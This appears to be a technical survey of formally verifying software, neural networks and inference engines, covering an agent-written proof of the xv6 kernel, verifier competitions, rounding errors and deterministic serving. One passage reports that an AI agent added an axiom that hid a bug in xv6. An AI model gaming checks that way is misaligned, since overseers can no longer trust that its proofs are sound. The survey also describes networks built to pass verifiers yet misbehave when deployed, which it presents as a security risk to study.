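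The light bulb's processor has one core and runs one program, without interrupts or page tables (the structures that give each program its own view of memory). Later work has extended the approach without adding these features. *Foundational Integration Verification of a Cryptographic Server* (Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues, 2024) applies it to a server that controls a garage door. A related project combines a pipelined processor with a real-time operating system for embedded devices, but *Rigorous Hardware Software Codesign for Secure Compartmentalization on Embedded Devices* (Vijayaraghavan, 2025) lists the processor as still in progress.

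### What the xv6 console may print

xv6 is a small operating system written for teaching. It supports multiple processes, files and pipes, runs on several cores, and can recover its file system after a power failure. Its developers did not design it for verification, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich changed little beyond fixing bugs and removing some debugging features for students.

Their main theorem covers only what an outside observer could record, which is when the power goes on and off and which bytes pass through the serial console (a simple text connection). The table gives some of their examples.

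| The user types | The console may then show |
|---|---|
| echo hello world | "hello world", or a permitted error such as "exec echo failed" |
| echo again > f, then cat f \| grep a after a reboot | "again", or a permitted error |
| seccomp xx | anything until the next reboot, then only permitted output |
| echo xx > /sh | anything, even after a reboot |

The seccomp command runs an unverified program, here called xx, in a sandbox that stops it from opening or deleting files. The program can still write to the console, so it could print a fake command prompt. The last command overwrites the shell, the program that reads the user's commands. If h is the complete history of the console, the theorem has the form

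disciplined(h) → legal(h),

where disciplined means that the user has entered only supported input, and legal means that all the output is permitted. A separate guarantee has no such condition: whatever the user types, xv6 keeps its own data consistent, and no program can corrupt its memory.

A theorem about printing two words covers a great deal of code, because any error in memory management or the file system that could change the output would make the theorem false. The theorem must hold no matter how eight cores interleave their work, when an interrupt arrives, or where a power failure stops a write to disk.

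The xv6 result is only a safety property, which rules out wrong outputs but doesn't guarantee any output. Kaashoek and Zeldovich point out that anyone can check that xv6 does print by running it in QEMU, which emulates a computer. They did not prove that every process eventually makes progress, or that one process cannot learn another's data. The result is weaker in these respects than some earlier ones, since Lööw and colleagues proved that their program halts and seL4 has a confidentiality proof. xv6 can also halt deliberately when it runs out of certain resources, such as space in memory for file records.

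### A proof about 8,725 instructions

xv6 consists of 6,657 lines of C and assembly code, which an ordinary compiler turns into 8,725 RISC-V instructions. Kaashoek and Zeldovich proved their theorem about the bytes of the resulting 41-kilobyte binary. This takes the compiler, assembler and linker out of the trusted base, because a compiler error would be an error in the bytes, and the proof would fail. It also avoids the question of what the C code means, on which seL4's proof and CompCert's could differ. In place of these tools, the trusted base contains a short Python script that copies the binary into Rocq.

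The proof has to handle eight cores changing the same memory. Checking every possible order of events would be hopeless, so Kaashoek and Zeldovich use concurrent separation logic, in which code may change a memory location only if its proof holds ownership of that location. Suppose several cores increment a counter protected by a lock. The lock is a word in memory that holds 0 when free and 1 when taken. Let P stand for ownership of the counter. At every instant, the following must be true:

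*The lock holds 0 and P is stored with it, or the lock holds 1 and P is not.*

To take the lock, a core uses an indivisible instruction that writes 1 and returns the old value. If the old value was 1, another core has the lock and the code tries again. If it was 0, P passes to the code that took the lock. That code can then load the counter, add 1 and store the result, and the proof can treat these three instructions as if nothing else were running, since no other code can hold P. Releasing the lock gives P back. A function that changes the counter without taking the lock doesn't have P, so its proof can't be completed.

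AI agents running in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, wrote most of the proof. They wrote 1.27 million of the development's roughly 1.6 million lines of Rocq, and other tools generated the rest. The work took 102 days, including building the framework, and cost less than $3,000 in subscriptions, plus the cost of renting computers. The part specific to xv6, excluding the user programs, has 109 lines of specification and proof for each line of xv6's source. seL4 has 19 lines of proof per line of source, but the xv6 proof works at the level of individual machine instructions, and the agents often wrote out steps that a person would have left to automation, because this made the proof faster to check.

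The two researchers typed 6,058 prompts, with a median length of 13 words. They chose the overall design and many of the intermediate concepts, because the agents were poor at inventing abstractions and at deciding which code should own which data. The agents first tried to prove facts about the file system in terms of raw disk blocks, and the specifications became too complicated to finish. The researchers then insisted on treating files and directories as abstract objects.

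Any change to xv6's source moves addresses throughout the binary and breaks proofs. The researchers updated xv6 26 times, and the agents typically needed 35 minutes to repair the proofs, though the slowest repair took 12.2 hours. People would probably not be willing to repair proofs after every recompilation, so verifying the binary directly may be practical only with AI.

Rocq checks whether a proof is correct, but not whether the theorem guarantees anything useful. Near the end of the project, the researchers asked an agent to archive the notes on completed work, and it replied that crash safety was unfinished. The theorem at that point assumed that every reboot began with a fresh disk, so it guaranteed nothing about files that survived a crash. An agent had recorded this in a long design document that the researchers had not read in full. Another time, an agent added an axiom that hid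 a bug in xv6. The project's automatic checks expose such additions by listing every axiom behind the final theorem, but no tool can detect every unrealistic assumption in a definition.

### The machine beneath the proof

For the processor, Kaashoek and Zeldovich used the formal specification of RISC-V adopted by RISC-V International, the organisation that maintains the instruction set. The specification is written in Sail, a language for describing instruction sets. It breaks each instruction into smaller events, such as fetching the instruction, looking up an address in the page tables and reading memory. This division matters because another core can change a page table in the middle of a lookup.

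The Sail model describes only one core, so the researchers wrote their own models of shared memory, the console, the disk controller, the interrupt controller and power failures. They model memory as a log of writes. Each core has a position in the log, and a read may return the value an address had at that position or any later one, so a core can briefly read an old value after another core has changed it. Instructions called fences move a core's position forward. The disk controller reads and writes memory on its own while the cores run. Kaashoek and Zeldovich know of no earlier machine-checked proof of an operating-system kernel that includes such a device.

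The main theorem depends on about 21,000 lines of definitions from the Sail model and 4,627 lines that the researchers wrote themselves. Together, these are almost four times as long as xv6's source code. The proof shifts much of the need for trust from xv6 to these definitions, though the Sail model has many other users who might notice mistakes in it.

To check their models, the researchers wrote 77 small test programs and ran them, where possible, on QEMU, a commercial RISC-V board and a simulation of another processor. They then tried to prove that the model could produce each result. They found 35 discrepancies, many of them harmless. But the disk model completed requests strictly in order, while QEMU sometimes reordered them, and an early memory model ruled out stale reads that QEMU produced. The theorem did not cover the machines used in the tests until the researchers corrected these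 models and the affected proofs.

The Sail model fixes the size and layout of the cache of recent address translations, and in one test QEMU kept a translation that the model would have discarded. RISC-V's standard memory rules also allow more reordering than the researchers' model, so the theorem doesn't cover chips that reorder more than the model allows.

### Thirteen bugs

The project found 11 bugs in the xv6 operating system, ten in the kernel and one in a user program.

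| Part of xv6 | Error | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| File system | Marked a deleted file's inode as free too early | Inode lost until the next reboot |
| File system | Allowed new files in deleted directories | System halts |
| File system | Did not check the number of links to a file for overflow | System halts |
| File system | Did not log a write that failed partway | File contents later change back |
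| Scheduler | Did not reset an interrupt flag | Core sleeps although a process is ready |
| Program loading | Did not clear old instructions from the cache | New program runs an earlier program's code |
| Process table | Changed a process's parent without the right lock | Conflicting changes |
| Console | Two routines used different locks for one port | Output buffer overflows |
| Startup | Did not enable automatic updates to page tables | Unhandled errors on some hardware |
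| kill command | Accepted process number 0 | A future process dies as soon as it starts |
| grep program | Treated a full buffer as the end of the file | Search stops at a line of 1,023 bytes or more |

Testing would have been unlikely to find some of these bugs. xv6's developers had tested it only on QEMU, which starts with automatic page-table updates on, although the RISC-V specification requires them to be off. QEMU also did not reproduce the stale instructions that the researchers saw on the physical board. The console bug appeared only when the researchers combined two proofs. Each routine was correct if it had sole control of the port, but they could not both have it at once. The kill bug violated none of xv6's internal rules, and the researchers noticed it when they had to write down what the command should do.

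The twelfth bug was in the official Sail model. Processors set a bit in a page-table entry to record that a program has used the page. In the model, a core could read an entry and then write it back with this bit set, without checking whether the entry had changed in between. If another core had cleared the entry to free the page, the write restored the entry, and a program could regain access to memory that no longer belonged to it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found the bug when they could not prove that xv6's page tables stayed consistent. The model's developers agreed that it was a bug, and the fix makes the check and the write one indivisible operation.

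This bug was found because the model allowed something that correct hardware should never do, which made the theorem impossible to prove. Leaving out something that real hardware does is a more dangerous error, because it makes the proof easier and the proof may then succeed for software that fails on the actual chip. Only a comparison with hardware, or a careful reading of the model, would reveal the mistake. Software and hardware engineers also use the same official model, so one error can affect both groups. For example, a processor that restored cleared entries in the same way would have matched the faulty Sail model, and its designers could have proved it correct.

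The remaining bug was in the tool that translates the Sail model into Lean. In Sail, the expression "A and B" does not evaluate B if A is false. The Lean version evaluated both, so any changes B made to the machine's state took effect even when A was false. An agent found the error while converting the finished proof from Rocq to Lean. The Rocq proof's trusted base includes a similar translator.

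### What AI systems lack

All these stacks are small. The xv6 binary fits in 41 kilobytes, and the other systems run one application or a few simple tasks. AI models usually run on mainstream operating systems thousands of times the size of xv6, and they also depend on the inference engine, the GPU kernels and their compilers.

The Silver and xv6 proofs also avoid floating-point arithmetic. Silver's arithmetic instructions work only on integers, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich left floating-point and vector instructions out of their configuration of the RISC-V model. Adding fixed-width integers gives the same result in any order, even when the sum wraps around. Neither proof therefore involves rounding, or results that depend on how the hardware divides up a sum.

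Good documentation was just as important. The researchers either designed the processor themselves or used a public instruction set, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich could compare their hardware model with an emulator, a physical board and a simulated processor. No comparable formal model exists for the graphics processors that run most AI models.

Finally, people can specify what these systems should output. The specification for the word-counting program needs only a definition of a word, and the one for a Nim program needs only the rules of the game. Even so, the xv6 theorem uses 1,591 lines to define the permitted console output for a few small commands. Nobody can write a similar definition of a chatbot's correct answers, so a theorem about an AI stack would have to cover something narrower, such as a bound on the error in the logits.

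## Does a proof about a network hold when the network runs?

A correct proof about a neural network may not apply to the deployed network, because nearly all such proofs assume exact arithmetic and that network rounds its numbers. For small networks in 32-bit arithmetic, a proof can account for the rounding, but it certifies fewer inputs. In 16-bit arithmetic, the best-developed method for doing this has so far certified nothing on standard tests.

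### What network verifiers prove

Most network verifiers try to prove local robustness, which means that a classifier gives the same label to every input in a small ball around a given input. For an image, the ball often contains every image in which every colour value is within ε of the original, where ε is a small number such as 1/255, one step on the usual 256-level scale.

Testing every image in the ball is impossible. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs, has 3,072 colour values. If each value can go up one step, go down one step or stay the same, the ball contains 3³⁰⁷² images, a number with 1,466 digits.

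Bound propagation starts with the range of each input and calculates a range for each neuron, layer by layer, until it has a range for the output, so the verifier doesn't have to test images one by one. Suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1 and two neurons, h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, −x). The function max(0, ·), known as ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. The output is y = 1.5 − h₁ − h₂, and the verifier has to prove that y is always positive. Each neuron lies between 0 and 1, so the calculated range for y is −0.5 to 1.5. This range includes negative numbers, so it doesn't prove that y is positive. It is too wide because the calculation allows both neurons to equal 1 at once, which cannot happen.

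The verifier can then split the problem. If x is between −1 and 0, h₁ is 0 and y is at least 0.5. If x is between 0 and 1, h₂ is 0 and y is again at least 0.5. The two cases together prove the property. In this method, called branch and bound, the verifier keeps splitting until it has proved every case, found a counterexample or run out of time.

Exact solvers encode the network as logical or numerical constraints and search for an input that breaks the property. Each ReLU neuron either passes its input on or outputs zero, so k neurons can have up to 2ᵏ on-off patterns. Solvers rule out many patterns at once, but the problem is NP-complete, and no known method solves every case quickly.

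A verifier is sound if every property it confirms is true, and complete if it can confirm every true property. Both terms usually refer to the exact-arithmetic model of the network.

### How large a network can they handle?

An annual competition gives the best picture of the field. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 tools. α,β-CROWN, which combines bound propagation with branch and bound on a graphics processor, won both years. In 2026 it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and refuting 1,182.

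The table shows the best result of any tool on some of the 2026 benchmarks. "Settled" includes both proofs and counterexamples.

| Benchmark | Parameters | What may vary | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 measurements | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | every colour value, by 1/255 | 200 of 200 (next best 123) |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | every colour value | 160 of 200 |
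| TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | every colour value | 178 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | from one pixel to the whole image | 18 of 18 |

The number of parameters alone is a poor measure of how hard a network is to verify. Some of the problems for VGG-16, the largest network in the 2026 competition, involve changes to only a single pixel. Another benchmark has image generators with up to 68 million parameters, but only five of their inputs vary. VGG-16 has been a benchmark since 2022, and tools also attempted it in 2025.

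The vision transformers are the closest in design to language models, but their designers deliberately kept them small, at two or three layers. They also replaced layer normalisation, a standard component of transformers, with a simpler alternative. A tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties, 77 more than any other tool. Ladner and colleagues warn that this benchmark may not catch a tool that wrongly reports a proof, because its designers removed most cases with counterexamples.

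Ladner and colleagues counted 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples from the verifier NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum, ten from ACT and one from α,β-CROWN. An early prototype had 955, which its developer attributes partly to a late bug in how it wrote out counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers created with Claude Code in two months, came second in the competition and had none. The verifiers have not been proved correct, so they belong in the trusted base. In the longer term, the organisers aim to require tools to output a proof that a separate program can check.

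Training networks for robustness makes them easier to verify but less accurate. One CIFAR-10 network classifies 84% of images correctly when trained to withstand changes of 2/255, but only 57% when trained for 8/255. Even for networks trained this way, α,β-CROWN timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 properties, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each.

Methods that only bound a network's overall sensitivity can handle much larger networks. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) cites work that extends them to image classifiers and other models with billions of parameters. These methods prove the same kind of property and also normally assume exact arithmetic.

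### Why is there no such property for a chatbot?

Robustness is convenient to verify because nobody has to define what a cat looks like. The network only has to give similar images the same label, and two images can reasonably be called similar if their colour values differ only slightly. Language has no equally good measure of similarity. Adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, and two sentences with no words in common can mean the same thing. A classifier also has one correct label per image, but a chatbot has many acceptable answers to most questions, and whether an answer is harmful can depend on who is asking and why.

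The closest benchmark in the competition is safeNLP, which is about recognising two kinds of message: questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, and medical queries. A separate model, Sentence-BERT, turns each sentence into a list of numbers. The benchmark takes variants of each sentence, made by adding typing errors, changing words and asking a language model to rephrase it, and uses the smallest 30-dimensional box that contains them all. The verifier has to prove that a small classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

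Two tools settled all 1,080 problems, proving 418 and refuting 662. But the proofs cover only a classifier with about 4,000 parameters. They do not cover Sentence-BERT, rephrasings that fall outside the box, or the chatbot's reply, which could be a lie even if the chatbot recognises the question "Are you human?" perfectly.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a robustness check to GPT-2, a language model from 2019 with 124 million parameters. The check tests whether the most likely next token stays the same when the numbers representing the input change slightly, not whether that token is correct. The method estimates the model's sensitivity and multiplies the estimate by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, it certified 54% of the samples at a radius of 0.002, but tests revealed that some certificates were unsound. Raising the factor to 2 removed these and reduced the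 certified share to 40%. Because the factor was adjusted to fit the tests, the certificates are strong evidence of stability but not formal proofs.

### Why the order of operations matters

Even where the property is clear, a proof about exact arithmetic may not hold for the deployed network. Verifiers also use floating point, and carefully designed ones account for their own rounding. In interval arithmetic, when a sum can't be represented exactly, the verifier rounds the lower end of the range down and the upper end up. The range therefore always contains the exact answer, but Szász and colleagues show that it may not contain the deployed network's output.

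Their sum of 2⁵³, 1 and −2⁵³ shows this. In double precision, the neighbours of 2⁵³ + 1 are 2⁵³ and 2⁵³ + 2, so interval arithmetic gives the following results.

| Order | After the first operation | After the second |
|---|---|---|
| 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ | [2⁵³, 2⁵³ + 2] | [0, 2] |
| 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 | [0, 0] | [1, 1] |

Both ranges contain the exact answer, 1. Suppose the verifier uses the second order and the deployed network uses the first. The verifier finds that the result is exactly 1, but the network computes 0. The verifier could then correctly prove the property "the sum is at least 1" for real numbers, yet the deployed network would violate it.

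Szász and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic is reliable for a deployed sum if the machine adds in a single fixed order and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding. But if the machine may use any order, there are always some inputs and some choice of order for which the verifier's range misses a possible output. Adding the numbers from largest to smallest or sorting them by absolute value does not fix this. More sophisticated methods, including the one behind α,β-CROWN, have the same weakness because they reduce to ordinary interval arithmetic when the network only adds constants.

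There are too many possible orders of addition to check them all. Adding numbers two at a time, there are three ways to add three numbers, 15 ways to add four and 34,459,425 ways to add ten, and a language model routinely adds thousands. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the order with the smallest or largest result is NP-hard in general.

They also show that someone can build a network that passes every verifier they tested but behaves differently once deployed. Rounding is therefore a security problem as well as a source of small accidental errors, since a network's supplier may be dishonest.

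The competition's organisers ran into the same gap when they checked counterexamples. A tool may find an input that breaks a property in its own arithmetic, but the reference software may compute a slightly different output that satisfies the property. Earlier rules accepted small violations of the constraints, so two tools could give opposite answers and both be right, one about the original property and the other about the relaxed one. In 2026 the input had to satisfy the constraints exactly. If the reference output fell short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still received its points, but its answer did not count against tools that claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that no definition of a valid counterexample is independent of the implementation in such borderline cases.

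### Counterexamples to a verified certifier

Murray credits Jia and Rinard with first showing that a verifier could approve inputs for which rounding produced a counterexample. Their 2021 attack worked on complete verifiers, whose answers are exact enough to reveal how far an input is from the boundary between two labels. They could choose an input just over ε from the boundary, so that the verifier approved it, and then look for a point within ε of it that rounding pushed across the boundary.

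It was less clear that this would work on more cautious methods. Murray studied certifiers based on a Lipschitz constant, a number L that limits how fast a network's output can change. The certifier takes the margin, which is the score of the winning label minus the score of a rival, and checks that

margin > L × ε.

Suppose the margin is 3, L is 10 and ε, the straight-line distance between two inputs, is 0.2. Then no permitted change can reduce the margin by more than 2, so the label is safe. L has to hold for all inputs, so it usually overstates the sensitivity near any particular one, and that overestimate might have been enough to cover the rounding error.

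Murray tested a certifier that Tobler and colleagues had formally verified. The certifier calculates with exact fractions, so it makes no rounding errors, but its proof assumes that the network makes none either. Murray searched near the boundary between labels for pairs of inputs that lay within ε of each other and received different labels from the network, even though the certifier had approved the first input. The search succeeded on all three networks that Tobler and colleagues had used in their evaluation: two for small greyscale images (the MNIST and Fashion MNIST collections) and one for CIFAR-10.

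In 32-bit arithmetic, the counterexamples involve values of ε far too small to matter in practice, and the inputs are artificial. In the 16-bit formats float16 and bfloat16, Murray found counterexamples more easily and at larger values of ε, some large enough to be meaningful. Counterexamples also occur in 64-bit arithmetic, but with a much smaller effect.

Nothing was wrong with the certifier's proof. Its assumption of exact arithmetic was false for the network that ran.

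### How much can rounding change a dot product?

Most of a network's arithmetic consists of dot products. A neuron with n inputs multiplies each input zᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds up the n products. The standard bound on the rounding error, leaving aside numbers too large or too small for the format, is

|computed − exact| ≤ γ × (|w₁z₁| + … + |wₙzₙ|), where γ = (1 + u)ⁿ − 1.

Here u is the largest relative error that one rounding can cause. The machine rounds each product once when multiplying and at most n − 1 more times when adding it to the others, so the exponent is n. If nu is less than 1, γ is at most nu/(1 − nu), which is easier to use.

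For n = 4,096, a typical layer width in a language model, the results depend heavily on the format of the running total.

| Format | u | nu | nu/(1 − nu) | (1 + u)ⁿ − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| float64 (double) | 2⁻⁵³ | 4.5 × 10⁻¹³ | 4.5 × 10⁻¹³ | 4.5 × 10⁻¹³ |
| float32 (single) | 2⁻²⁴ | 0.00024 | 0.00024 | 0.00024 |
| float16 | 2⁻¹¹ | 2 | no bound | 6.4 |
| bfloat16 | 2⁻⁸ | 16 | no bound | 8.6 million |

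In float32 the error is at most 0.024% of the sum of the products' absolute values. The error can still be a large share of the answer if positive and negative products mostly cancel. If the absolute values add up to 100 but the exact answer is 0.5, the error could be as much as 0.024, or about 5% of the answer.

In bfloat16, nu is 16 and the usual formula gives no bound. The other form gives a bound of 8.6 million times the sum of the absolute values, which is useless as a guarantee. These are worst cases, and rounding errors often partly cancel, but ordinary inputs can produce large errors too. If a program adds 4,096 ones in bfloat16, one after another, the total reaches 256 and stays there. The format has only eight significant binary digits, so 257 is not representable and rounds back to 256. In float16, the total stops at 2,048.

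The counting argument holds for any order of additions, which gives this bound an advantage over interval arithmetic. The sum of 2⁵³, 1 and −2⁵³ takes two additions, and the absolute values total about 2⁵⁴. The error is therefore at most about 2 × 2⁻⁵³ × 2⁵⁴ = 4, so every order must give a result between −3 and 5. That range contains both 0 and 1, but it is much wider than either interval in the earlier example.

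Software can avoid the worst of the problem by storing numbers in 16 bits and keeping the running total in 32. The product of two bfloat16 numbers has at most 16 significant bits, so it fits exactly in float32, and γ falls back to about 0.00024. Rounding the final total to bfloat16 then adds an error of up to 0.4%. *FloatLib* (George, Adkisson and Anandkumar, 2026) points out that the specification of a dot product therefore has to include the accumulator, the register that holds the running total, as well as the format of the weights.

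The specification also has to define when rounding happens. Many processors have a fused instruction that multiplies two numbers, adds a third and rounds only once. George and colleagues give an example with 16 significant binary digits: (1 + 2⁻⁹) × (1 − 2⁻⁹) − 1. The fused instruction returns the exact answer, −2⁻¹⁸. Separate instructions round the product to 1 and return 0, so a compiler that replaces one version with the other changes the deployed network.

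### What the corrected certificates cost

Murray extended the Lipschitz method to cover rounding. For each layer ℓ, the theory calculates a limit Dℓ on the distance between the deployed network's values and the exact ones:

Dℓ = αℓ × Dℓ₋₁ + βℓ.

βℓ is the new rounding error in the layer, and αℓ is the largest factor by which the layer can amplify errors from earlier layers. If α is 3 and β is 0.001 in every layer, the limit grows from 0.001 after the first layer to 0.004, 0.013 and 0.04 after the next three. The certifier also checks that no number can become too large for the format anywhere in the ball.

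The new check is

computed margin > L × ε + E₁ + E₂.

E₁ covers rounding at the original input, and E₂ covers it at any other input in the ball that an attacker might choose. Together, they serve as the safety distance δ that the exact claim needs to hold for the deployed network.

Murray formalised the theory in about 9,000 lines of Rocq, building on LAProof, a library of theorems about rounding in linear algebra. ChatGPT helped develop the proofs. Claude Code then wrote the Rocq version over several weeks, while Murray repeatedly checked the definitions and main theorems. The only axioms concern standard properties of matrix norms. The certifier is about 2,000 lines of Python, which Murray audited against the Rocq theory but did not prove correct.

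Murray tested the corrected certifier on eight combinations of network and number format, with at least 30 counterexamples in each, and it rejected every counterexample. On ordinary test images in float32, the loss in performance depended heavily on the network.

| Images | ε | Certified, assuming exact arithmetic | Certified, allowing for rounding | Average increase in required margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
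| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.50% | 4% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 83.65% | 82.16% | 9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 109% |

The network may well be robust on most of the 27% of CIFAR-10 images that lost their certificates, but the bound on rounding error is too loose to prove it. Murray attributes the larger loss on CIFAR-10 to its number of inputs, 3,072 compared with 784 for the other two collections.

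Measurements can tighten the bound at the original input. Before deployment, the certifier can run the network on an image in both float32 and float64 and compare the results. It then needs the worst-case formula only for the tiny error that remains in float64. This doesn't work for E₂, because nobody can measure every other input in the ball. With this tighter bound, 25.57% of CIFAR-10 images are correctly classified and certified, compared with 35.95% if one assumes exact arithmetic.

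The method could not certify any test image in float16. Murray excluded bfloat16 because nu is about 3 even for MNIST's 784 inputs. The method therefore provides no guarantees in the 16-bit formats where Murray found the most serious counterexamples.

It also covers only simple networks in which every neuron in a layer connects to every neuron in the next. The activation function must introduce no rounding, which allows ReLU but rules out sigmoid and tanh. Transformers also use exponentials, division and square roots, each of which would need its own error bound. The basic dot-product bound holds for any order of summation, but Murray's theory does not explicitly handle mixed precision or other runtime behavior that departs from standard floating-point rules.

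Other verifiers designed to cover rounding also have limits. Murray compared the new certifier with ERAN, the only publicly available tool Murray knew of that was said to cover rounding on networks of this size. ERAN verified 47% of a sample of 100 CIFAR-10 images, but for a smaller set of changes, and it takes tens of seconds per image, while Murray's certifier takes about a millisecond. Both of the bound-propagation methods that ERAN uses gave wrong results in Szász and colleagues' tests. FMIPVerify, which represents floating-point networks as optimisation problems, has handled only greyscale images reduced to 7 × 7 pixels.

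### Changing the network to suit the proof

Engineers can make the deployed arithmetic easier to reason about instead of finding better bounds. For example, they can fix the order of operations in the inference engine so that a verifier can follow it step by step. The verifier must then model that order exactly, and a change to the engine can invalidate the proof.

Another approach is to use fixed-point numbers, which are integers with an agreed scale. With a unit of 1/256, the program stores 1.5 as 384. Additions then give the same exact result in any order as long as the total stays in range, which is easy to guarantee for a dot product. The product of two 8-bit integers is at most 16,384 in magnitude, so 4,096 such products add up to at most about 67 million, far below the 32-bit limit of about 2.1 billion.

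The program still rounds when it scales the total down to 8 bits for the next layer, but only once, at a known point and by a limited amount. For this reason, Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as a promising route to sound verification. Functions such as exponentials remain difficult because a program must approximate them. The arithmetic must also handle overflow consistently. Some processors replace any result that is too large with the largest representable number, which makes the order of operations matter again. With a limit of 127, 100 + 100 − 100 gives 27 when evaluated from left to right, while 100 − 100 + 100 gives 100.

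Converting a trained network to low-precision weights, known as quantisation, also changes the network that a proof must cover. Suppose a classifier's margin is 0.34a + 0.34b − 0.66c. When a, b and c are all 1, the margin is 0.02 and the first label wins. Rounding the weights to one decimal place gives 0.3a + 0.3b − 0.7c, so the margin becomes −0.1 and the first label loses. A proof about the original weights would still be valid, but it would not cover the quantised network that was shipped.

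The straightforward fix is to verify the quantised weights themselves. Each one is an exact number, so a verifier can use the value in the file. But the proof then applies only to that file, so a company that offers the same model in 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions needs three proofs. Each proof still has to account for rounding in the calculations between the layers.

Quantised networks can be hard to verify and can lack robustness. The 2026 competition included three extremely quantised traffic-sign classifiers, in which nearly every weight is 1 or −1. α,β-CROWN refuted 36 of their 45 robustness properties, and no tool proved any of them.

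Proofs about rounding need a formal definition of the arithmetic. Flocq has long provided one for Rocq, and several newer libraries provide one for Lean. George and colleagues' FloatLib covers the standard binary formats, decimal numbers and user-defined formats, with any precision. It has several implementations of each operation, some faster than others. A Lean proof shows that each certified implementation returns exactly the specified result for every input, including infinities and the two signed zeros. FloatLib's developers also checked its binary arithmetic against an independent test suite in more than 102 million cases and found no differences.

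With such a library, a proof about a dot product can specify each number's format and when each rounding happens. But FloatLib's guarantees apply only to its own software implementations. A graphics processor does its arithmetic in circuits, so a proof based on FloatLib covers the deployed network only if those circuits round as the specification requires.

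## Can an inference engine be verified?

Even if every circuit rounds as its specification requires, a language model on a server can compute different logits for the same request, because the inference engine affects the order of the arithmetic. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) built an engine and proved that it computes identical logits for identical requests, whatever other work it is doing. They did not prove that those logits are correct, and no other project seems to have proved this for an engine.

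### Why one prompt gives different logits

A chatbot usually picks each token at random, with probabilities that depend on the logits, so some variation is deliberate. At temperature zero, the engine always picks the token with the highest logit, so the variation should disappear. Thinking Machines sent a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and received 80 different completions. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

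Rounding rarely changes a token, but one changed token affects everything after it. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again under load. The two outputs often matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, but in most cases almost no tokens matched immediately after it. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that changing only the load on SGLang, an open-source engine, changed its final answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems.

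Batching is the main cause. With many requests, each processor core can compute whole sums by itself. With only a few, that would leave most cores idle, so the software may divide each sum among several cores and combine their subtotals. For example, the exact sum of 2²⁴, 1, 1 and −2²⁴ is 2, but one core adding them from left to right in single precision gets 0. If two cores each add a pair, they get 2²⁴ and −(2²⁴ − 1), which combine to give 1.

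How an engine handles long prompts also matters. For every token, each attention layer computes a key and a value, two lists of numbers needed in the calculations for later tokens. The engine stores them in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them. It processes the prompt's tokens together (prefill), then generates the answer one token at a time (decoding). It may also prefill a long prompt in chunks to avoid delaying other users.

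Suppose 80 tokens are in the cache, 48 are new, and a GPU kernel works in blocks of 32. If the kernel handles cached and new tokens separately, it needs three blocks for the cached tokens and two for the new ones. If it handles all 128 together, it needs four. The two methods group the additions differently, so the rounding can differ.

An engine can also reuse keys and values from an earlier request that began with the same text, or delete them when memory runs short and recompute them later. The calculation for a given token therefore depends on what other users have recently sent.

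### Deterministic serving modes

Engines can remove this variation by fixing the order of the additions. An ordinary GPU kernel might split 1,000 cached tokens into four pieces of 250, one per core, and use a different number of cores under a different load. Thinking Machines proposed fixing the size of each piece instead. With a size of 256, the tokens always split into three pieces of 256 and one of 232. With batch-invariant GPU kernels, whose results for a request do not depend on the rest of the batch, all 1,000 completions about Feynman were identical.

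SGLang and vLLM, another open-source engine, both offer modes based on this idea. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes a beta feature that makes outputs independent of batch size and request order. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* more broadly claims "fully deterministic inference" that also works with chunked prompts and, for most versions of the attention code, with cache reuse. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek built batch-invariant GPU kernels into the software that trains and runs its V4 model.

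Qin and colleagues tested both modes on a single Nvidia H200 graphics processor. They compared all the logits bit by bit, so even a difference too small to change the chosen token counted as a mismatch. The batch tests ran the same prompts alone and in various batches, and the chunk tests divided prompts in different ways. For the prefill–decode tests, they generated a response and then supplied it as part of a prompt. Both methods should give the same logits at each position. The reuse tests compared fresh calculations with ones that used the cache.

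Both engines can run attention code from FlashAttention 3 (FA3) or code written in Triton, a language for GPU kernels. The table shows how many pairs matched.

| Engine and attention code | Model | Batch (of 296) | Chunk (of 90) | Prefill–decode (of 384) | Reuse (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, FA3 | Llama3.1-8B | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |
| vLLM, Triton | Llama3.1-8B | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |
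| SGLang, FA3 | Llama3.1-8B | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |
| SGLang, Triton | Llama3.1-8B | 296 | 90 | 3 | 13 |
| Vosti | Llama3.1-8B | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |
| vLLM, FA3 | Gemma3-4B | 193 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| vLLM, Triton | Gemma3-4B | 242 | 0 | 192 | 13 |
| SGLang, FA3 | Gemma3-4B | 206 | 70 | 5 | 10 |
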